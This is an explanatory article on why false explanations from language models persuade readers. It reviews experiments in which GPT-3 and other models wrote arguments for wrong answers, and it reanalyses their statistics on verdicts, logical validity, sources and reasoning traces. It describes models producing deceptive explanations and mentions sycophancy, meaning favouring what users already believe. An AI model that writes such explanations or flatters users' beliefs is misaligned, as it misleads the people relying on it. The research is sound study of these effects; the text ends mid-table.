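# Textual features that make false AI explanations convincing

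## What a deceptive explanation is and how its effect is measured

In research on artificial intelligence, a deceptive explanation is a text that gives reasons for a false answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce one on almost any subject, and people often accept both the answer and the reasons. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to find out which features of the text lead people to accept them.

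*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a misinformation experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote explanations supporting false claims. One claim was that the black box in a plane is black, but the boxes are bright orange so that searchers can find them after a crash. GPT-3's one-sentence explanation was that the box is "actually painted with a corrosion-proof aluminium paint" that usually goes by the name of matte black.

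That sentence has most of the features researchers have tested. Its reason supports its answer, since something painted matte black is black. It is short, at sixteen words. It sounds confident because it includes "actually" and has no hedge such as "probably". It is easy to read, although the technical phrase "corrosion-proof aluminium paint" suggests that the writer knows about aircraft. The black paint is a specific but invented detail. Someone who believed that black boxes are black after reading the sentence could have been persuaded by any of these features, or just by the word TRUE at the start.

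### Verdicts, premises and validity

The verdict is the bare answer, here TRUE. A premise is a separate claim that the text offers as a reason. An explanation is logically valid when its premises, if true, would establish the verdict, even if they are actually false. An explanation is sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same experiment, defines a deceptive explanation as one that tries to justify calling a true statement false or a false statement true. An explanation that defends a correct verdict counts as honest, even if its reasoning is poor.

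Four examples from the experiment's trivia questions show that true and false explanations can each be logically valid or invalid. The last column uses the coding by Danry and colleagues, who first broke each explanation into premises, inferences and a conclusion.

| Claim | Verdict and reason | Reason true? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards | False: she has won three | Yes | Yes, and so sound |
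| The Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators | False: it has only 44 | No | Yes |
| The Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators | True: it has more than the Chrysler Building | Yes | No |
| M&M stands for Mars and Moordale | True: Forrest Mars Junior formed Mars, and a friend, Marvin B. Moors, joined | No | No |

The comparison with the Chrysler Building is an invalid argument, even though its premise is true and its verdict is correct, because a building can have more elevators than its neighbour and still have fewer than seventy. The argument from the figure of 44 elevators is valid, but its verdict is wrong.

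Every deceptive explanation has a false premise, a gap between its premises and its verdict, or both. If the premises were true and the argument valid, the verdict would also be true, and the explanation would not be deceptive. A reader can spot a gap by reading the text carefully, but to spot a false premise they have to know or look up the relevant fact, such as how many elevators a building has.

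Deciding whether an explanation is valid requires judgment more often than the definition suggests. Danry and colleagues require that the truth of the explanation "necessarily implies" the truth of the verdict, but ordinary sentences seldom meet that standard without unstated premises. The black-box explanation is valid only if an object's paint determines its colour. That premise is uncontroversial, but other cases are less clear, and two careful coders could fill in different premises. Danry and colleagues coded the explanations independently and discussed their disagreements.

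### Lies and mistakes

An explanation can be deceptive under this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. Someone may request false explanations to spread propaganda or attract views. A model may also hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact, or draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. It may also favor what the user already believes, a tendency called sycophancy, which training on human feedback may encourage.

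Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot cites lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures). Vaccine makers do use both, but no evidence shows that either contributes significant greenhouse gas emissions. The same text could result from a propagandist's instruction or from an error by the model. Intent depends on the prompt, the training and the person using the model, none of which a reader can see from the text alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that hallucinated answers often match correct ones in tone and fluency, so the writing style doesn't help much either.

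Experimenters have obtained false explanations in different ways. Danry and colleagues dictated the wrong verdict to GPT-3 and collected its reasons. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three models answer exam and trivia questions and then explain their answers, so the errors were the models' own. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1's own mistakes on problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and in one condition they instructed another model to argue that R1's answer was correct. Dictated errors are probably easier to spot on average, because a model's unprompted errors tend to occur on questions that are hard for people too. Comparing numbers across these studies therefore requires caution.

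### Weighing the argument or going by cues

The usual account of why length or tone can sway people comes from social psychology. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) propose that people judge a message by two routes. On the central route, people weigh its arguments against what they already know, a process called elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on peripheral cues, which are features that can sway them without any weighing of the arguments, such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title, or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and people can fall anywhere along it.

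How much a reader weighs the arguments in a text depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the topic affects the reader personally. Ability falls when the reader is distracted, finds the text hard to follow, or doesn't know the subject. As either one drops, the reader relies more on cues and less on the quality of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with students taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who has studied relates each question to the material, while one who hasn't may think just as much, but about exams in general, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer or that "c" has already come up twice.

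People usually ask an AI system a question because they do not know the answer, so many of them cannot judge the arguments in its explanation even if they want to. Petty and Cacioppo predict that such readers will weigh the arguments as far as they can, then use shortcuts based on cues. In AI explanations, length, a confident tone, technical wording and invented details should therefore sway readers who cannot check an answer more than readers who can. To study readers who cannot, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation but, the researchers assumed, too little to solve the problem.

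A reader who does not know how many elevators the Empire State Building has can still see that 44 is fewer than 70. People who know nothing about a subject cannot test an explanation's premises, but their ability to test its logical validity may be mostly unaffected. If so, logically invalid explanations should be somewhat less convincing even to them. Petty and Cacioppo do not draw this distinction, but it follows from the definitions.

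Petty and Cacioppo's theory is hard to test because it allows the same variable to act as an argument, as a cue, or as an influence on how much a person thinks. A longer explanation, for example, may contain more premises, look more thorough, or tire the reader. The theory can therefore account for any effect of length after the fact. An experiment can test the theory only if it varies the readers' ability or motivation to think as well as the text.

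Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions based on cues to fade sooner than those based on arguments. Most experiments on AI explanations cannot detect this difference. Danry and colleagues, for instance, collected the final rating right after the explanation and list the short time span among the study's limitations.

### Belief change, reliance and false trust

The simplest measure is belief change, the difference between a person's ratings of a statement before and after seeing an explanation. Danry and colleagues asked people to rate a statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), showed them the AI's feedback and let them revise the rating. When they compared deceptive with honest explanations, they used the absolute size of the change, so a move from 2 to 4 counts the same as a move from 4 to 2. This means that a reader who moves away from the AI's position because its explanation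 is silly makes that explanation look more persuasive. Their separate analyses of the ratings themselves show the direction of the effect.

Reliance means adopting the AI's answer, and over-reliance means adopting a wrong one. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they gave the same answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. High reliance is therefore not necessarily a mistake if the reader has no better basis for an answer.

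False trust is the share of the accepted answers that are in fact wrong. Palod and colleagues define it as

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose an AI system gives a reader 100 answers, 50 of them right. The reader accepts 60, of which 25 are wrong. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, in this case 25 ÷ 60, or about 42%. It depends on the AI as well as the reader. Someone who accepts everything would have a false trust of 50% with this system and 5% with a system that is right 95 times in 100. For this reason, Palod and colleagues showed every participant four right answers and four wrong ones.

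### Calibration and discrimination

Two further measures require the reader to put a number on each answer, namely the probability that it is correct. A reader is well calibrated if those numbers match the facts, so that answers rated at 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. To measure the mismatch, Steyvers and colleagues sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

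expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If a reader rates 40 answers at 90% and 24 of them are right, the gap in that bin is 30 points. If the same reader rates another 60 answers at 50% and 30 of them are right, the gap in that bin is zero. The calibration error is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0, or 12 points. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size give the same result.

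Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the general level of confidence. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher rating:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A reader who rates three right answers at 42, 55 and 70 and three wrong ones at 30, 45 and 60 rates the right answer higher in six of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues averaged between 0.59 and 0.60 when they read ordinary AI explanations. The models' internal probabilities for the same kinds of answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out some of the information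 in those probabilities.

A person can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, for example by giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct when the system is right half the time.

### More acceptance, no more discrimination

If a more confident tone raised each of the six ratings in the AUC example by ten points, their order would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.67. But a reader who accepts every answer rated above 50 would now accept five answers instead of three, and two of those would be wrong instead of one.

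Suppose a reader judges 100 answers and accepts 35 of the 50 right ones (70%) and 25 of the 50 wrong ones (50%). If longer explanations raise both rates by ten points, the reader accepts 70 answers, 30 of them wrong. That is five more wrong answers than before, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, and the AUC, calculated for yes-or-no judgments by counting ties as half, is still 0.60. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises only from 42% to 43%.

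A property of an explanation persuades without informing if it raises people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. One would expect this pattern from a peripheral cue, and its harm grows with the AI's error rate. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations had this effect, raising confidence without making people better at telling right from wrong answers. An experiment can detect the pattern only if it includes both right and wrong answers, each with and without the property. A study that shows people only false claims can establish that a property persuades, but readers might have had good reason to respond to it if it tends to accompany correct answers in ordinary use.

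In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Participants who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Both rates were higher with explanations, which Palod and colleagues call "persuasive but not informative". But acceptance of right answers rose much more, so by their own formula false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, and the share of correct judgments rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. The explanations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative. With only 25 people in each condition and four wrong answers per person, the difference of under four points in wrong answers accepted is well within chance.

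Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the explanation argued both for and against the answer, accepting 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. The one-sided explanations lowered false trust even though participants accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong answers, which the false-trust figure alone doesn't show. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are therefore more useful than that figure.

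## What any explanation adds, whatever it says

An explanation may persuade people partly because it is present, whatever it says. If so, an experimenter who compares a long, confident explanation with a bare answer could conclude that length or confidence caused an effect that any explanation would have had.

### Empty reasons at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that an empty reason can persuade people comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university library in New York, two experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Sometimes they gave no reason, and sometimes they gave a real one, that they were in a rush. Other times they gave a reason that applies to anyone using a photocopier, asking, "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"

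When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when it comes with a reason, and that they attend to what the reason says only when agreeing would take some effort.

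The jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of only five people, because each of those groups had 15 members. In a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman puts the standard error of that 33-point difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) at 14 points. With small and big favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, an increase with a standard error of 11 points. The evidence that it works for small favours but not for big ones is also weak, because the two effects differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19.

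Attempts to repeat the result have had little success. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran three more experiments at photocopiers and found that people did respond to what the reason said. They agreed less often when the person asking said "because I don't want to wait" than when the person claimed to feel really sick. Two of the experiments, with 42 and 96 people, also used requests from the original study and did not reproduce its result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than that of popular books, which treat "because" as a magic word.

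*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of adding reasons to text messages that reminded teenagers to wear a motion sensor. Some messages opened with a reason such as "Because your participation is precious". According to a summary by the behavioural-science consultancy Irrational Labs, the teenagers who got reasons wore the sensor for about 75 hours in the week, no longer than the others.

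Even if the photocopier result were solid, it would be weak evidence about false explanations, because accepting a wrong answer usually means believing it, whereas a person can let a stranger go first out of politeness while thinking the reason silly.

### Empty explanations in an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, such as that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

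People typically answered "agree" to most of the questions about trust when they saw either kind of explanation, and "neutral" when they saw no explanation. Eiband and colleagues conclude that empty explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. Answers to the most direct question fit this conclusion less well, since six of the ten people who saw real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three of the ten who saw empty ones.

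The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the scenario said that the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people did in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, chance alone would produce a split of none against four about 9% of the time. Here too, the supposedly empty text made a claim, which was that people would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but all four people who picked the salad after reading this text said they wanted the best result for the mother.

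Eiband and colleagues suggest that later experiments should include an empty explanation as a baseline, because a comparison with no explanation does not separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation. But the larger experiments on language models have mostly compared explanations with answers alone, as Danry and colleagues did with news headlines.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

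The most informative of these experiments is by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 13 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of those the person's final answer was the same wrong one. The participants said they judged the answers by the explanations, the sources and whether ChatGPT contradicted itself.

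Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 American adults, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with links to sources, and one with both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

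The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because, on most of the questions chosen, the wrong answer was the one they would have guessed anyway. Agreement rates therefore overstate how much people relied on Theta, and the differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves.

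Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, multiplying the odds of agreeing by about 1.8 (β = 0.60 in a logistic regression, p = .002). It raised agreement with wrong answers by only 4.6 points. The standard error of that rise is roughly three points if the answers are treated as independent, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers. The evidence is stronger when answers with sources are included. Explanations then raised agreement about equally for right and wrong answers, from 70% to 79% for right ones and from 73% to 80% for wrong ones. The standard error of each rise is about two and a half points, so the two rises are too close to tell apart.

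On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well Theta justified its answer, participants gave explanations of right answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Answers without an explanation averaged less than 3. About two thirds of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask after an answer without an explanation, compared with only 28% after an explanation.

Kim and colleagues didn't test an empty explanation, so nobody can say how much of the extra agreement one would have produced. In their experiment, explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points on average. The mere presence of a reason could plausibly account for at most that much, unless the content of the explanations put people off.

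### Sources and contradictions

Sources were the only addition that made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Links to sources cut agreement from 78.2% to 68.2% when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, and raised it by six points when Theta was right. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (β = −0.83, p = .002).

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Participants rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they opened a source, 24% when they had sources but didn't open them, and 20% when they had no sources. Part of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks, but the links did lead to real pages that mostly had the facts right. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken links might do harm by making a response look trustworthy.

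Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of showing sources. With both on the screen, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 76.9%, almost as high as with neither. People may have felt less need to check after reading a satisfying explanation, but they clicked only slightly less when one was present, and that difference could be chance.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of the continent's 430 million, which is about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one (p = .002).

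This is weak evidence that people can check an argument's logic without being able to check its facts. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers noticed the contradictions afterward instead of writing matched versions with and without one. People may simply have had more doubts about those three questions. Still, about seven in ten readers accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, close to the 73% who accepted wrong answers with no explanation.

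### Reasoning traces and exam problems

Palod and colleagues used much harder exam problems and compared more kinds of explanation. Besides the one-sided and two-sided arguments, they tested reasoning traces (the working text that some models generate before answering) and short summaries of those traces. They call the traces "persuasive but not informative" too.

The claim depends on how often people accepted wrong answers, which one can work out from two other figures in the paper. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all their judgments that were correct. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. It follows that

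wrong answers accepted = 100% + recall − 2 × accuracy

With only the solution, recall was 60.9% and accuracy 53.8%, which gives an acceptance rate of 100 + 60.9 − (2 × 53.8), or 53.3%. Palod and colleagues also report the acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the derived ones by at most about one percentage point.

| Shown with the answer | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (printed) | False trust |
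|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the reported figures, people who read a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who read no explanation, within 0.2 percentage points. The trace readers also accepted far more of the right answers, so if anything, the traces helped.

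Each percentage in the wrong-answer columns is based on only about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points. Even the widest gap, 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, could easily be due to chance. Only two differences from the group without explanations exceed twice their standard error. People accepted right answers more often with traces and with one-sided explanations than with no explanation. Accounting for each person having made several judgments would weaken these two results as well.

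In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation at all, although they write that traces and explanations "significantly increased false trust". They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the other groups came from the same pool of high-school graduates, so this suggestion implies that explanations helped those groups tell the difference.

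Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. A trace that feels helpful may make readers less careful, or readers who have already decided that an answer is right may be more likely to call the trace helpful.

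The results of Kim and colleagues and of Palod and colleagues are compatible. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points in the large experiment and four in the small one, which was too small to distinguish between effects of those two sizes.

### Arguments for and against common sense

Most readers have to rely on the explanation when a question is an exam problem or concerns an obscure fact. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) instead used questions that people can judge from everyday experience. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated one argument that a bedroom is plausible because it is private and quiet, and another that it is implausible because it is "a communal space shared with others in many households".

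The researchers took 100 such questions from two standard test sets and paired each with its accepted answer and with one wrong answer, making 200 question-answer pairs. They collected 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each pair received five ratings with an argument in favour, five with an argument against and five with both. Ratings without any argument came from their earlier study. The results below are averaged over the two test sets.

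| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| For and against | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers look more plausible but right answers look less plausible. Across all answers the two effects nearly cancelled out, so an average would have hidden both. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs arguing. The pattern may also reflect a difference between raters. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of data collection, and if the new raters were more inclined to use the middle of the scale, ratings would fall for right answers and rise for wrong ones even if the arguments persuaded no one. That can't be the whole explanation, because arguments against wrong answers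 pushed their already low ratings lower.

Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it avoids using the older ratings. Switching from one to the other changed ratings of right answers by 0.88 points and of wrong answers by 0.93. What the text argued therefore had a large effect beyond that of having a text at all, and the effect was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The argument's length in words was almost unrelated to how far ratings moved.

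Two experiments showed people arguments both for and against the AI's answer, with opposite results. The exam-takers seemed to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the groups were small. The common-sense raters saw less difference between right and wrong answers than people who had read no arguments. The exam-takers had little information besides the text, so an objection to the AI's answer could give them a reason for doubt they would not have found themselves. The common-sense raters already knew the answers to questions such as whether a bedroom is private, so a clever objection could only confuse them.

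## The experiment on logically valid and invalid deceptive explanations

In the common-sense experiment, ratings depended heavily on whether an argument supported or opposed an answer. Danry and colleagues examined a finer difference, whether a false explanation persuades people more when it is logically valid. Their experiment offers the most direct evidence on this question, but several of its published numbers are easy to misread.

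### How GPT-3 wrote the explanations

The researchers collected true and false news headlines and had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each one. This gave every headline an explanation for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict. The prompt included 12 example explanations, drawn at random from a public dataset of 12,836 statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. As a result, GPT-3's explanations read like short fact-checks, with many references to polls, officials and newspaper reports.

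GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked the explanations automatically, preferring those closest in meaning to the headline and with the fewest repeated words. They fact-checked the top-ranked explanations using professional fact-checkers' procedures and coded each one as logically valid or invalid. Then they dropped explanations at random until the valid and invalid ones were roughly balanced. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They used the same method to build a second set from 28 trivia statements, taken from a true-or-false quiz in *Cosmopolitan*.

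The 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues lists all the texts. Of the 28 deceptive explanations of headlines, 14 are coded "valid" and 14 "invalid", and the honest ones are split the same way. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, grade level or subjectivity. The researchers do not report comparing valid and invalid texts on these measures.

### What the participants did

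A group of 589 Americans rated headlines, and another 610 rated trivia. Each person saw 20 statements in random order and rated each from 1 to 5 before and after the AI's feedback. The slider for the second rating started at their first rating. In the headline group, 300 people saw an explanation with every verdict and 289 saw only the word TRUE or FALSE. In the trivia group, the numbers were 311 and 299. Participants also rated their knowledge of each topic and answered questions that measured cognitive reflection and trust in the AI.

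About half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants learned this only at the end. Some probably noticed errors along the way and discounted the later feedback. A system that people had good reason to trust might have influenced them more.

### What the explanations added to the verdicts

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points beyond the effect of a bare wrong verdict (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points (p = 0.0001). Both figures are regression interaction terms, which compare one difference with another. Explanations changed belief in false headlines by +0.25 points when they were deceptive and by −0.07 when they were honest, and the 0.32 is the gap between those two effects. The −0.72 is the difference between that gap and the corresponding gap for true headlines.

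Adding up the coefficients gives the average final rating in each group. For false headlines with a deceptive explanation, for example, the sum is 1.68 + 0.71 − 0.07 + 0.32 = 2.64.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

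Compared with wrong verdicts alone, deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.25 points. The verdicts had a larger effect. Without an explanation, replacing a right verdict with a wrong one changed belief by 0.71 points on false headlines and by 1.01 points on true ones. But people who saw only wrong verdicts still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, while people who also saw deceptive explanations believed the false headlines more.

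On trivia, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict barely changed the average rating of false statements, which was 3.48 without an explanation and 3.47 with one. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so accept a verdict without reasons.

### Were deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

The titles of the 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper both claim that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones. The claim rests on the average size of the change in people's ratings, regardless of direction. For false headlines, the average change was 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one; for true headlines, it was 0.94 and 0.54.

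These figures also show roughly what people believed at the start. After an honest explanation, false headlines were rated 1.61 on average, and ratings had moved by an average of 0.39, so the starting average was at most 2.00. After a deceptive explanation, the average was 2.64 and the movement 0.68, so the starting average was at least 1.96. Together these limits put the starting average between 1.96 and 2.00, assuming both groups of ratings started at the same level, which random assignment makes likely. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. The ranges are narrow because nearly all the movement was toward the AI's verdict, so few people can have moved away from a verdict because its explanation was silly.

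If the average belief rating for a false headline starts at 2.0, it can fall by only one point but rise by three. Honest explanations moved belief nearly 40% of the available distance on false headlines, and deceptive ones moved it a little over 20%. On true headlines, honest explanations moved belief about 30% of the distance and deceptive ones about 40%. By this measure, neither kind was more persuasive overall.

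An earlier pilot had found deceptive and honest explanations about equally persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, showed 14 headlines to 128 people and scored their ratings for accuracy from 0% to 100%. Deceptive explanations cut accuracy from 62.7% to 25.8% on false headlines and from 53.1% to 41.7% on true ones. Honest explanations raised it to 79.3% and 83.9%. Averaged over true and false headlines, accuracy fell by about 24 points with deceptive explanations and rose by about 24 with honest ones. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the explanations to an AI or to a human fact-checker. Every participant in the pilot saw explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the verdicts.

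### The effect of logical validity

Logical invalidity lowered the effect of deceptive explanations by 0.35 points on false headlines (standard error 0.14, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues found no significant effect of invalidity on true headlines (p = 0.13) or on trivia (−0.13, standard error 0.19).

The 0.35 is an interaction term too. The coefficients add up to these average ratings of headlines:

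| Explanation | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, valid | 1.66 | 3.70 |
| Honest, invalid | 1.78 | 3.72 |
| Deceptive, valid | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Deceptive, invalid | 2.35 | 2.46 |

People believed false headlines 0.23 points less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. They believed them 0.12 points more after an invalid honest explanation than after a valid one, as expected if poorly argued corrections are less effective. These two differences add up to the 0.35. Only the 0.23 measures how much less persuasive the invalid deceptive explanations were. The paper does not report its standard error. If the errors for honest and deceptive explanations were independent, it would be about 0.11, and the difference would be just over twice that.

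For true headlines, the direct difference is only 0.02 points. The test of whether validity matters differently for true and false headlines was not significant (p = 0.13), so the experiment is weak evidence that validity matters only for false headlines. Danry and colleagues think it might, because persuading people that something false is true is harder and takes a logical argument. Casting doubt on something true may take less. One deceptive text attacked a true headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings by claiming that a conservative group had paid for the poll. That would be a reason to distrust the ratings, though it would not make them wrong.

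Danry and colleagues write in their discussion that they do not find that logically invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines affect people. Their coefficients contradict the plain meaning of this statement. After an invalid deceptive explanation, belief in false headlines was 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57 points higher than after an invalid honest one, and it was also above the starting level of about 2.0.

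The statement is easier to defend if it means that an invalid explanation adds nothing to the word TRUE. False headlines averaged 2.39 after TRUE alone, 2.35 after TRUE with an invalid explanation, and 2.58 after TRUE with a valid one. On this reading, a false verdict persuades people by itself, and only a valid argument makes it more persuasive. But the researchers did not report a test of this comparison.

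These numbers don't measure whether people can spot a bad argument. Participants rated the headlines but were not asked whether the reasons supported the verdict or whether anything was wrong with the text. Someone may have rated a headline lower because they noticed a gap in the logic, because the text was off the subject, or because it was dull. Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the gap, but the result would look the same if no participant could have said what was wrong with any of the texts. They also recommend teaching people to analyze arguments, which the experiment did not test.

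### Ratings from people who saw no explanation

Danry and colleagues say they limited the validity analysis to ratings made with an explanation present. That should leave 6,000 ratings, from 300 people who each rated 20 headlines. But the regression table lists 11,780 ratings, which is 20 from each of the 589 people in the headline group, including the 289 who saw only verdicts.

The averages show that the validity regression also included people who saw no explanations. Participants who saw deceptive explanations gave false headlines an average rating of 2.64. In the regression, the averages for valid and invalid deceptive explanations are 2.58 and 2.35. These could not both be below 2.64 if the regression covered only people who saw explanations.

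How much this matters depends on how the researchers classified the ratings from people who saw no explanation, which the paper does not describe. They may have labeled each of these ratings with the validity of the explanation the person would have seen. In that case, validity could not have affected nearly half of the ratings, and its true effect on readers may be larger than the estimate. Or they may have left these ratings at the default value, "valid". Then nearly three quarters of the ratings counted as following a valid deceptive explanation of a false headline would have come from people who read no explanation.

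The reporting also contains smaller errors. The coefficient for true headlines is −0.31 in the paper's text and +0.31 in the table. The table on the size of belief changes labels its columns as headlines and trivia, but the numbers of ratings show that they are false headlines and true headlines. The 2024 preprint says that invalid explanations significantly increased belief in false headlines, although the coefficient given beside that claim is −0.35. The 2025 paper corrects the sentence.

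### What the researchers coded as valid

The result for false headlines rests on 11 deceptive texts, four of them coded valid and seven coded invalid.

| False headline (shortened) | GPT-3's reason for calling it true | Code |
|---|---|---|
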